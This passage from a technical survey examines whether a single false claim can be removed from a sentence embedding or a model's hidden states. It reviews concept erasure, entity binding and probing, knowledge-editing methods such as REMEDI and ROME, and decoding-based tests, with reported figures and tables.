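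However, LEACE evens out the claim across sentences rather than strictly deleting it. Suppose half the sentences in a collection make the claim u, and the rest of each sentence's content varies in strength along v, regardless of whether the sentence makes the claim. Then c(x) is ½ for sentences with the claim and −½ for sentences without it. LEACE turns both the sentence with the claim, (1.6, 0.8), and the sentence without it, (0.6, 0.8), into (1.1, 0.8). The two are now indistinguishable because both contain half of the claim.

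This works for hiding someone's gender, but the editor of the Curie sentence wants to delete a claim. Belrose and colleagues show that when the labels are known, here meaning which sentences make the claim, erasure simplifies to a subtraction whose size depends on the label. In the example, the smallest edit subtracts ½u from the sentences with the claim and adds ½u to the others. To delete the claim instead, the editor can subtract all of u from the sentences that make it and leave the others alone, which also makes the class means equal.

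### One claim is not a population

All these methods remove an attribute that varies across a labelled population, but the task here is to remove one claim from one sentence. Suppose a collection of 10,000 sentences includes just one that says Curie was born in Paris. That sentence forms a class by itself, so its vector is the class mean. The equal-means condition then requires its edited vector to equal the mean of the other 9,999 edited vectors. This removes the Paris claim, along with the prizes and everything else that made the sentence different from the average.

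A broader label, such as "gives a false birthplace", provides more examples, but its direction would mostly miss the specific city, as the label vectors for "location" did.

Even with plenty of examples, other claims can get in the way. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove this for any two attributes that tend to occur together. Suppose 80% of the sentences that place Curie's birth in Paris mention her prizes, and only 30% of the others do. Let m₁ be the mean edited vector of sentences that mention the prizes, and m₀ the mean of those that don't. If the edit has completely hidden the Paris claim within each of these groups, from linear classifiers at least, m₁ and m₀ are the same with or without the claim. The overall means of the two classes are then

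with the claim: 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀

without the claim: 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₀

The difference between them is 0.5(m₁ − m₀). LEACE requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, and then no linear classifier can detect the prizes either. The editor must therefore either lose the prize information or leave the Paris claim detectable among sentences with the same prize information.

He and colleagues found this leak in practice. They applied LEACE to four models' embeddings of celebrity photos, using 85 pairs of attributes. In all four models, the erased attribute remained detectable among photos with the same value of the other attribute. They also tested chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a classifier trained on all the embeddings predicted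 it less well than the diagnosis alone would have. To fix this, they modified LEACE to equalize the means within each diagnosis, accepting that the diagnosis itself gives some information about the tube.

### Matched sentences

An editor can avoid the conflict by writing sentences for the purpose. Take many sentences about Curie, and write each one with and without the claim:

- "Marie Curie, who was born in Paris, studied radioactivity" and "Marie Curie studied radioactivity"
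- "Marie Curie, who was born in Paris, had two daughters" and "Marie Curie had two daughters"

Every other topic now appears equally often with and without the claim, so the 80% and 30% in the example above become equal and the conflict disappears. The difference between the class means is now the average shift that the claim causes, and the editor can subtract it from the stored vector of the sentence about the prizes. The editor needs the same encoder and needs to know what the false claim is, but doesn't need the original text.

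The method assumes that the claim shifts every sentence's vector by about the same amount and in about the same direction. Barančíková and Bojar found only that the same edit tends to produce similar shifts. More pairs give a better estimate of the average shift, but they can't reduce the difference between that average and the shift in this sentence. If the cosine between the two is 0.7, subtracting the best multiple of the average still leaves an error 0.71 times as long as the true shift.

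The method also assumes that the pairs isolate the claim about Curie's birth, but the clause also adds the word "Paris", so the average shift includes both. This matters if the target sentence also includes the true claim that Curie taught in Paris. The editor could check by building a second set of pairs with the clause "who taught in Paris". If the two average shifts are nearly the same, they mostly reflect the city, and subtracting either one would damage the other claim.

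Finally, the target sentence has to resemble the pairs. A shift measured on short, single-clause sentences may be too large for a sentence with five claims if the encoder gives each claim less weight when a sentence contains more of them. The editor would then have the right direction but the wrong strength, as in the second row of the table.

### Erasing the verdict, the language or the source

The experiments closest to removing a falsehood remove the truth direction. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds of answer with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.97 in eleven language models. In five of these models, they then used RLACE to project out the correctness direction, and the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. INLP lowered the AUC step by step,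 and removing the first direction caused the largest drop.

Removing the correctness direction erases the verdict on whether a claim is true but leaves the claim itself. One of the paper's examples of a falsehood is that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If one of the 817 questions were about this, it would contribute only about a thousandth of the average difference between right and wrong answers. The correctness direction would therefore contain almost nothing about Sydney, and removing it would leave the information about Sydney in place. Cho and colleagues measured only whether the verdict was still readable, not what else survived. But removing one direction from GPT-2's hidden states leaves the other 767 dimensions unchanged, so it would be surprising if the content of the answer were lost.

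Projecting out a correctness direction may not even remove the true-or-false signal for other kinds of data. Cho and colleagues tested erasure on the same kind of data they had used to find the direction. A correctness direction learned from a different dataset, HaluEval, had an absolute cosine similarity of only 0.08 with the original. Projecting out the original would remove less than 1% of the HaluEval direction's squared length, so a probe trained on HaluEval could probably still flag false answers like those in that dataset.

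Erasure has been much more successful at removing the language or source of a document. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) noticed that embeddings of tweets and of US congressional bills form separate clusters even when they concern the same topic. They used LEACE to erase the source from these embeddings, and the language from embeddings of court summaries and news articles. In one multilingual search test, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was their counterpart in the other language rose from 18% to 83%. The edited embeddings also did as well as the originals on standard benchmarks not used to fit the eraser.

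Languages fit the method's assumptions far better than claims do. Every document has a language, there are hundreds or thousands of examples of each, and the same court case often appears in two of them, which makes the data similar to matched sentences. LEACE moves German and French documents to a point halfway between the two languages, but this doesn't affect a search, which depends only on the documents' positions relative to each other. It does matter for a false claim, because a vector halfway between "born in Paris" and no birthplace is still partly wrong.

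Fan and colleagues model an embedding as a sum of uncorrelated parts: one for content, one for source or language, and one for other influences. They warn that projection can still alter the content part if that part overlaps with the one being erased, as v overlapped with u.

Holsteg and colleagues address this problem directly. Their method, which they call SPLICE and later papers call SPLINCE, adds a condition to LEACE. Let z be the label to erase and y a label to protect. If Σ_xz lists how each entry of the vectors varies with z, and Σ_xy does the same for y, the projection P must satisfy

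PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

The first equation removes all linear information about z, and the second preserves the linear relationship with y. Of the projections that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the vectors least. If z marks the Paris claim and y marks the prize claim, this corresponds to the oblique projection that sent u to zero and left v unchanged.

They also prove that the angle doesn't affect the predictions of a linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors without regularization (a penalty on large weights). Any two projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions, because the classifier's weights can adjust during retraining to compensate. The angle does matter for a system that stays fixed, such as a language model or an existing search index, which is when someone would want to edit a single vector.

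SPLINCE requires the editor to list what to protect and find labelled examples of it, so a sentence with four claims needs three more labels. The result of He and colleagues also applies to SPLINCE. If the Paris and prize claims tend to occur together in the training sentences, protecting the prize information leaves the Paris claim detectable among sentences where that information is the same. Matched sentences solve this too, because they remove the association.

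### What survives a linear edit

Making the means of two groups equal stops linear classifiers from telling the groups apart, but not nonlinear ones. Suppose two sentences with a claim have the values −1 and 1 on some entry, and two sentences without it both have 0. Both means are 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from this entry, but squaring it separates the two groups perfectly. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) point out in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that nonlinear classifiers can still recover an attribute after linear erasure. They instead look for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not only their means. This typically requires removing more dimensions, so the editor must balance hiding the attribute against keeping the other information in the vector.

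Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace projection with two neural networks. They train one to compress each embedding into a code that is independent of the attribute, and the other to rebuild the embedding from the code and the attribute's value. Giving the second network a different value replaces the attribute instead of deleting it. They prove that the code keeps everything except the attribute if the rebuilding is perfect, the code is independent of the attribute, and the attribute is independent of everything else in the text. Claims often violate the last condition, since a person born in Paris, for example, is more likely to speak French.

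Whether nonlinear traces matter depends on what will use the edited vector. A search index compares vectors by dot products, perhaps after rescaling them, so it behaves much like a linear classifier. The layers of a language model are nonlinear and can turn a nonlinear trace back into a linear one. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives an example from outside language. The experimenters used LEACE on one layer of the model to erase a measure of how spread out an astronomical object is. One attention step later, a linear probe could read the measure almost as well as without the erasure. Belrose and colleagues try to prevent this by erasing an attribute at every layer, but their results for LLaMA show how much that can degrade the model's performance.

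LEACE's guarantee also covers only the vectors used to fit it. According to He et al., a linear probe trained to its optimum on those same vectors must have an AUC of exactly 0.5, so that score doesn't measure how well the erasure works on new sentences. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, tried to erase seven traits, such as humour and sycophancy, from the hidden states of three language models. They fitted LEACE on 120 examples and used separate ones to train and test a new probe. LEACE reduced the probe's average accuracy from 89.3% to 66.3%, still above the 50% that guessing would give. An editor with only a few dozen matched sentences will probably have similar trouble.

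Their study also covers a softer kind of filter, which shrinks directions instead of removing them. It multiplies each direction by

1 / (1 + α²λ)

where λ measures how much the hidden states with the trait vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the filter. The result can be small but never zero. A new probe was exactly as accurate after this filter as before, at 89.3%. To see why, suppose a filter shrinks the first entry of (1.6, 0.8) to a tenth, giving (0.16, 0.8). A probe that multiplies the first entry by ten gets back the original number. Any linear edit that someone can reverse leaves all the information available to a new probe.

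Subtracting the same vector from every sentence in a collection is reversible too, and a probe can compensate by changing its constant. Subtraction hides a claim only if the editor applies it just to the sentences that make the claim. The editor must know which sentences those are, and a vector stored without its text doesn't have that label.

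## Removing a property from one entity and not another

Suppose a sentence says that the nurse and the CEO both live in Singapore, which is false of the nurse and true of the CEO. Projecting the direction for "lives in Singapore" out of the sentence's vector removes Singapore for both of them, because even a perfect direction for that property does not specify whose home to remove.

A related problem arises when a sentence gives two people different homes. "The nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO lives in Canada" contains the same words as "the nurse lives in Canada and the CEO lives in Singapore", so their word vectors have the same sum. Subtracting the vectors for "the nurse lives in Singapore" from that sum leaves the sum for "and the CEO lives in Canada". This is correct for the first sentence but wrong for the second, in which the CEO lives in Singapore.

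A representation has to record which property belongs to which entity, which psychologists call the binding problem. A plain sum of vectors records only which properties and entities are present.

### Binding by multiplication

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a remedy based on the tensor product. A role is a slot, such as the nurse's home, and a filler is whatever occupies it, such as Singapore. Multiplying every entry of the role's vector by every entry of the filler's vector gives a matrix that represents the pair. The sum of these matrices represents the sentence.

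Let the nurse's home have the vector (1, 0), the CEO's home (0, 1), Singapore (1, 2) and Canada (3, 1). Adding all four vectors gives (5, 4) for both sentences, but the sums of products differ.

| Matrix | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse × Singapore | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| CEO × Canada | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Sum for the first sentence | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Sum for the swapped sentence | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

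An editor who knows the role and the filler can now subtract one pair. Subtracting nurse × Singapore from the first sentence's matrix leaves exactly CEO × Canada. If both people live in Singapore, both rows of the matrix are (1, 2). The same subtraction changes the nurse's row to (0, 0) and leaves the CEO's row at (1, 2), so the matrix still encodes that the CEO lives in Singapore.

Subtraction stays exact when the roles overlap, but the matrix is harder to read. If the CEO's role is (0.6, 0.8), looking up the nurse's home in the first sentence returns Singapore plus 0.6 times Canada. An editor who subtracted that result would remove some of the CEO's home as well.

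The scheme has other drawbacks. The matrices are large, and distinguishing "lives in" from "was born in" needs either more roles or a third factor. A pair stated twice is still counted twice. The tensor product scored about as well as plain addition on phrase similarity. It is a design for a representation, and ordinary encoders don't store their output this way, so we have to look inside language models to see what they do instead.

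### Matching tags

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt gave models short texts about where people live, for example placing Alice in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, then asked which city one of them lived in. They proposed that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID vector, to the hidden state of each name and each country:

Alice: f(Alice) + e₀, France: f(France) + a₀

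Bob: f(Bob) + e₁, Thailand: f(Thailand) + a₁

Here f gives the content of a word, e₀ and a₀ are the tags for the first pair, and e₁ and a₁ are those for the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches the one on "Bob".

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the homes. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference a₁ − a₀ by averaging over 500 samples, so that the content specific to each country would cancel out. They added it to the hidden state at "France" and subtracted it from the one at "Thailand", keeping the text's other hidden states fixed. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, a 30-billion-parameter language model, still chose the answer the original text supports.

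| Edit | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

Swapping both kinds of tag restores the original pairs, as the hypothesis predicts. The score compares only the answers for the countries in the text, so it shows which answer the model ranks highest, not how confident the model is.

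The tags are partly independent of the subject matter. In texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones taken from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from a task about fruit and 71% with tags from coloured shapes, but only 47% with tags from short biographies; guessing gives 33%. The mechanism also became more reliable in larger models, but at least one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

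The swap is encouraging for an editor because it changes who has a property by adding and subtracting fixed vectors. But removing a tag only loosens the link between an entity and its property, without deleting the property. When Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the difference between the tags from the second pair, both pairs had the same tags and the model's accuracy fell to chance. France and Thailand were still in the hidden states, but the model had to guess which country Alice lived in and which Bob lived in.

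### Tags that record order

It matters what the tags represent, because an editor who finds matching tags on two words might conclude that the text connects them. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the tags mostly record order. They used texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, they found a direction along which the boxes' hidden states shifted steadily from the first box to the last.

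They then moved the hidden state for Box Z along this direction while the model completed "Box Z contains the". One step made the model answer "stone", and two steps "map". The steps didn't line up perfectly with the boxes. In this example, the third step gave "map" again, and the fourth skipped the coat in the next box and gave "string". Adding filler words at the start of the text barely changed a box's position along the direction, so that position doesn't simply reflect how many words came before.

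Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts so that the objects were no longer in the boxes, for example by saying that the coffee and Box Z "are scattered around". The first object and the first box still had similar places in the order. So a match in order is poor evidence that the text makes a claim about the pair, and an editor who treated every match as a claim would try to delete claims that the text doesn't make.

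### Reading claims out of hidden states

An editor also needs to turn the hidden states into a list of claims. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) made an early attempt in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They trained probes to judge propositions such as "the second beaker has two green" after instructions to pour, drain and mix. The probes got everything right for about 75% of the beakers. Assuming that nothing had changed would have been right for 63%. The probes got every beaker right in only 8% to 14% of texts, depending on the model.

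In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding to build the claims from smaller parts. Each text gives two people a country, a job and a favourite food, which makes six claims. At every token, simple linear probes check for a name, country, job or food from a fixed list. A second step compares the tags and attaches each country, job and food to the name that fits best.

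Comparing tags requires knowing which directions carry them. Feng and colleagues first moved the two pairs' tags to their midpoints, which made the model guess between the two countries. They then changed one person's hidden state by x and the matching country's by y, with opposite changes to the other pair, and measured the average probability of the right answers, F(x, y). With no changes F is 0.5, and it rises if x and y work as matching tags. The second derivatives

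H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

show how strongly each direction for names binds to each direction for countries. They kept the 50 strongest of the model's 5,120 dimensions.

The table gives the results for Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. "Overlap" is the number of claims in both the probes' list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. The last two columns show how well the model did when asked directly about each person.

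| Text | Probes: all six right | Probes: overlap | Asking: all six right | Asking: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |

A list of words can't show which entity has which property, and the binding step supplies most of that information. When 50 random dimensions replaced the learned ones, overlap on the templates fell to 0.33. We would expect that score from guessing the owner of each property, since three right claims and three wrong ones give 3/9. The score for Spanish was also low because the food probe found the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts, so many lists were wrong before binding.

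In the last row of the table, the hidden states still contained the text's claims when the model's answers did not reflect them. This suggests that an editor could use the probes to list a text's claims. Because the probes detect only what a text asserts and not whether it is true, the editor would still have to check the list against another source or use a truth direction.

The probes also have trouble with ordinary text. They were unreliable with three people because the tag comparison didn't clearly separate the second from the third. They also infer the relation from the type of property, so they always treat a country as a home. They would not distinguish "Curie was born in Paris" from "Curie taught in Paris".

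Stereotypes can also affect the binding. In one test, the text says that the nurse lives in Singapore and the CEO lives in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The model's answers often followed the stereotype instead of the text. The probes did so less often, but were still more accurate when the text agreed with the stereotype. An editor using these probes could delete a property from the wrong person.

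### A grid of people and relations

In a more recent account, each property has two coordinates, one for the entity and one for the relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts in which each entity has several properties, such as where an object was designed and where it was manufactured. They could predict both coordinates almost perfectly from the hidden state at the property, using two to five dimensions in a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct. When plotted in two dimensions, the properties form a rough grid, in which a property such as France might sit in the cell for the second entity and second relation.

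To test whether the model uses this grid, researchers moved a property's hidden state to different positions in it. The model was most likely to answer with that property when the hidden state was in the correct cell. Shifting the relation coordinate in the question by one made the answer for the next relation more likely. Large changes within the grid's dimensions reduced accuracy, but equally large changes in random dimensions had little effect.

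On the test with the nurse and the CEO, the new method bound gender to the right person 95% of the time when the text matched the stereotype and 94% when it didn't. The method therefore removes much of the difficulty the propositional probes had with this kind of text.

The grid would let an editor distinguish Curie's birthplace from her workplace, but relations with similar meanings have similar coordinates, so "works as" and "serves as" may be hard to edit separately. A grid learned from one subject also fitted other subjects poorly until the experimenters added a correction vector for each pair of subjects. They used only machine-written texts, and they note that models may also use other binding mechanisms.

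### Does binding rescue addition?

These results support a richer form of addition, but only within a single hidden state, which is roughly the sum of a word's content and a tag. A claim is a match between the tags on two hidden states, and neither state contains a vector that represents the claim.

The difference matters as soon as someone reduces the sentence to one vector. If the tags are exactly additive, the hidden states at the two people and two places in the nurse sentence add up to

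f(nurse) + e₀ + f(Singapore) + a₀ + f(CEO) + e₁ + f(Canada) + a₁

In the swapped sentence, Canada has the tag a₀ and Singapore has a₁, but the sum contains the same eight vectors, so an encoder that averages these hidden states loses the binding. The grid has the same weakness if its coordinates are added to each property. An averaged embedding can distinguish the two sentences only if the network's layers also record the pairs in some other way.

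Smolensky's matrix still shows which property belongs to which entity after the sum, because each property is multiplied by its entity's tag before the results are added. Language models seem to add the tags when they store a property and multiply when they look it up, since the propositional probes compare tags by taking a product of two hidden states. Feng and Steinhardt suspect that attention heads make a similar comparison. This way of storing and looking up properties works well while every token still has its own hidden state.

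An encoder could instead use the hidden state at the final token, which may combine information from the whole text. Evidence from ordinary language models is discouraging. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of objects in seven boxes, followed by instructions and an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Probes on CodeLlama-13B's hidden state at that last "the" predicted whether an object was in Box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, but probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%.

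The model's final hidden state apparently contained the information needed to answer the question and little else. An embedding model's final vector may keep more, because it has to serve many possible searches. But the result shows that a final hidden state doesn't necessarily contain every claim in the text, and an editor can't preserve a claim that is missing from the vector.

### Removing an object from one box

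Tang and colleagues also made an edit that comes very close to deleting a claim by projection. In their texts, an instruction such as "Put the watch into Box 1" adds an object to a box that already holds another. They trained probes to classify each object-box pair as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". They then projected the probe's directions out of the hidden state at the box number in the instruction, one layer at a time.

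In a few early layers, this edit made CodeLlama-13B leave out the watch and still list the object that was there before. It removed a property from one entity, kept that entity's other property and needed no replacement. However, it worked on short texts with a single instruction, chosen because the model had originally answered correctly. It also changed the hidden state where the text made the claim, before later layers had used the information, which isn't possible with only a finished sentence embedding.

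The same approach exposed a problem with how models follow instructions to remove objects. The word for a removed object seems to get a "remove" tag that suppresses the object in every box, not just the one the instruction names. This caused no errors in the original tests because no object appeared in two boxes. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the tag should cause errors. The table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out, and how often projecting out the tag at the best layer restored it in those cases.

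| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Brought back | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | Brought back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is only in Box 3 | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has one | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The pill example is the closest parallel to the nurse and the CEO who both live in Singapore. Telling a model to forget one person's home might make it less likely to mention the other's, so a written correction can have the same binding problem as a linear edit. The larger model did better in all three situations and almost never failed when the text put the object back.

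### REMEDI: a learned edit to one entity

Adding a tag can move a property, and projection can sometimes remove one. A third possibility is to write a new property directly into an entity's hidden state. This is what REMEDI does, a method that Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, introduced. To make the model treat Anita as a lawyer, it replaces the hidden state at her name with

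z = h_entity + W·h_attr + b

where h_entity is the original hidden state, h_attr is the average hidden state over a phrase such as "is a lawyer", and W and b are learned from examples. After training, the edit for any new phrase is a single vector added at one token in one layer.

Training adjusts W and b to minimize a sum of three terms:

−log p(new) + λ₁ log p(old) + λ₂ D

The first term makes the right continuation more likely, for example "concert hall" after "John went to work at" if the edit says that John plays the oboe. The second makes the old answer less likely. D measures how much the edit changes the model's predictions for the words in between, which helps keep the model from producing the new answer everywhere. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these effects.

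One experiment gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, sentences from real biographies that identified the person only by first name, and asked for the person's occupation. GPT-J ranked the right occupation first in 55% of cases, and a REMEDI edit that strengthened what the biography already said raised this to 71%. With no biography in the prompt, the edit raised accuracy from 5% to 66%. Llama-2-13b scored 71% from the biography alone, and the edit added one percentage point. The edit therefore seems to help largely by correcting a weaker model's failure to use its context.

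A harder test was to overwrite facts the model had learned in training, such as which sport an athlete plays. The next table compares REMEDI with stating the new fact in the prompt, fine-tuning and ROME. Fine-tuning (further training) and ROME both change the model's weights, but ROME makes a targeted change to one part of the network. "Resemblance" measures how similar the words in the model's descriptions of the entity are before and after the edit.

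| Method | New fact more likely than old | Similar entities unaffected | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the fact in the prompt | 80.2% | 100% | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2% | 100% | 24.8 |
| ROME | 100% | 79.1% | 27.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 10.6% | 28.6 |

The 100% score for similar entities is less impressive than it looks because REMEDI changes a hidden state only when the chosen entity appears, so separate prompts about other entities are untouched. The test doesn't measure whether editing the nurse also affects the CEO in the same sentence, where later tokens can attend to both hidden states.

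REMEDI also changes more about the entity than the chosen property. When Hernandez and colleagues gave Leonhard Euler the property "domain of activity is opera", GPT-J described him as a composer born in Venice. Euler was a Swiss mathematician, and the edit had not specified a new birthplace. They measured this effect with everyday concepts, for example by making an olive "made of metal". Features associated with the new one, such as being shiny, became 7.1 percentage points more likely on average, compared with 0.4 points when the prompt stated the new feature. Unrelated features rose by only 0.2 points.

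An editor sometimes wants this spread. A metal olive should no longer be edible, and a woman who wasn't born in Paris may not have been born in France. But Euler's new birthplace comes from a stereotype about opera and doesn't follow from the edit. A method that learns from correlations has no obvious way of distinguishing such stereotypes from real consequences.

Deleting a claim would require a different objective, because REMEDI always inserts a new property. Keeping only the second term would lower the probability of Paris as Curie's birthplace, but it would have to raise the probability of other cities. A better target would be the model's own predictions when given only the rest of the sentence, "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes". Training could then penalize any difference between those predictions and the predictions after the edit, for questions about both her birthplace and her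 prizes.

REMEDI writes the property into the entity's own hidden state, which may be the wrong place to edit. Feng and Steinhardt later found that models usually leave a property from the text at its own token and link it to the entity by a tag. If the text says that the nurse lives in Singapore, editing "nurse" may therefore add a second, conflicting home without removing the tagged "Singapore". More recent methods such as *Orthogonal Representation Editing* still replace one answer with another, so they don't show how to remove a property without replacing it.

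### When the fact is in the weights

ROME and fine-tuning change a model's output about Curie in every future text, while an edit to a hidden state affects only the text being processed. ROME and fine-tuning therefore carry a greater risk of altering facts about other entities. In the comparison above, ROME altered facts about similar entities roughly a fifth of the time.

But an edit should change some other facts too. If it moves Curie's birthplace from Warsaw to Paris, her country of birth should change to France and her prizes should stay the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether edits also change such related facts. If an edit gives Johnny Depp a son called Jack, the model should also say that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods of the time often failed to make these further changes,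 and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. Chang and colleagues' result on small weight updates suggests one possible reason.

If an edit removes the false claim that Curie was born in Paris from a sentence's vector, but "Curie was born in France" can still be read from the vector, part of the mistake remains.

Even the direct effect of an edit can be weaker than it appears. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues tested editing methods on ordinary question answering and found a success rate of about 38%, where earlier evaluations had reported about 96%. A major cause was that the earlier tests supplied the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the rest, so a model that would have started with the wrong word could still get credit for later words. REMEDI's 98.2% comes from a different test that is also lenient. It requires only that the new fact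 be more likely than the old one, even if the model would say something else.

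## Testing whether the claim is gone and the rest intact

Nobody can tell whether an edited vector still encodes the claim that Curie was born in Paris by looking at its 4,096 numbers. The most direct test is to turn the vector back into a sentence with a decoder, a model that writes text from a vector, and check which claims the sentence contains.

### Editing with autoencoders

The earliest experiments used autoencoders, which are pairs of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a sentence into one vector, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the sentence from it. Researchers can change the vector before decoding and read the resulting sentence.

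Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, showed why such edits often go wrong. If the networks are flexible enough, the decoder can reproduce the training sentences equally well however the encoder arranges their vectors. Similar sentences therefore need not have similar vectors, and a small edit to a vector may produce an unrelated sentence. To fix this, they deleted words from each input at random and trained the decoder to write the full original. Two sentences that differ by one word then often produce the same damaged input, so training favours giving them similar vectors.

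Researchers made a "tense vector" by subtracting the average vector of 100 present-tense customer reviews from that of 100 past-tense ones, then added it to or subtracted it from the vectors of other reviews. This changed the tense in 50% of cases when the autoencoder was trained with word deletion, and in 10% when it was trained without. With a similar vector for sentiment, a stronger edit preserves less of the original review, as measured by BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences the output shares with the original on a scale from 0 to 100.

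| Multiple of the sentiment vector | Sentiment changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 41 |
| 1.5 | 74% | 18 |
| 2 | 92% | 7 |

For example, "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" became "the food is tremendous and fresh" with the weakest edit and "the food is gigantic" with the strongest. In another review, a customer loved the authentic food and would come back. The weakest edit reversed only the second claim, so the customer would never come back, although the sentiment vector doesn't specify which claim to reverse. The next stronger edit reversed both claims and dropped the word "authentic".

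Other autoencoders of the period used the same arithmetic to change a sentence's subject or main verb. In *Unified Generation, Reconstruction, and Representation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an encoder and decoder into a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise in steps. One use they list is vector arithmetic followed by decoding, and their text experiments again used customer reviews.

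### A trained "difference" operation

Huang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces*, came closer to removing a claim. They trained an encoder, a decoder and a small network f together, so that

f(E(s₁), E(s₂)) ≈ E(s₁ without s₂)

for pairs in which s₁ contains all the information in s₂. The training examples came from Wikipedia edits that split one sentence into two. The output vector had to lie closer to the target sentence's vector than to those of other sentences, and the decoder had to be able to write the target from it.

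They scored the decoded sentences with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The trained network scored 64.3, and a version that used plain subtraction scored 62.3. The gap was much larger for combining two sentences, where a trained network scored 82.2 and addition scored 59.0.

So with an encoder trained for the purpose, subtraction can work about as well as a learned operation. Ordinary encoders did much worse. When Huang and colleagues kept existing encoders fixed and trained only the operations and the decoder, the best encoder scored 47.3, and SimCSE, a widely used one, scored 30.8. Those vectors may have lacked the necessary information, or the decoder may have failed to recover it.

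But ROUGE-L can't show that the unwanted sentence is gone. The unedited Curie sentence has eleven words, including all six of "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes" in order, so it already scores about 71.

The decoded sentences are more informative. In one example, the editor removes "The first edition of the dictionary was printed in 1940" from a sentence that also says the edition soon went out of print. The output is "However, it soon became out of print in 1958." The printing claim is gone, but "it" no longer refers to anything, as with "there" in the sentence about Curie returning to Paris.

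Another example starts with "They wanted to do more than just straight news" and "They hired comedians who were talented vocalists". After the two vectors were combined and the first sentence was removed, the decoder wrote "They wanted to hire talented comedians who were more vocal." The output kept "wanted" and "more" from the first sentence, and it no longer implies that they hired anyone.

### Decoding ordinary embeddings

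Embedding inversion can recover text from a vector even if the encoder wasn't designed for decoding. John Morris and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2023. One model writes a first guess from the target vector alone, and the encoder turns that guess into a vector. A second model then receives the guess, its vector, the target vector and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess. The encoding and correction repeat until the vectors are close enough or the computing budget runs out.

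In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) used inversion to see how gender edits change short biographies. One of their methods, MiMiC, shifts the vectors for one gender until their average and spread match those for the other. After this, human readers took 82% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 3%, and 86% of the men's biographies to be about women, up from 10%.

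They also tried LEACE, which should remove gender instead of switching it. Before the edit, readers identified 85% of the women's biographies as being about women and 11% as being about men. Afterwards, they identified 26% as being about women and 66% as being about men, and only 8% were unclear. Erasing gender mostly produced the opposite gender in the text. English biographies usually need a pronoun, so the decoder had to produce one. A birthplace is easier to leave out, but a vector halfway between "born in Paris" and no birthplace might still decode as some other city.

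The edits also changed facts unrelated to gender. When Avitan and colleagues switched male doctors to female, the decoded text often replaced "Dr." with "Ms." In another case, the biography of a lawyer, Barry Wax, mentioned an award for 2017–2018. The edited version said Ms. Wax received it in 2016 and added that she practised bankruptcy law.

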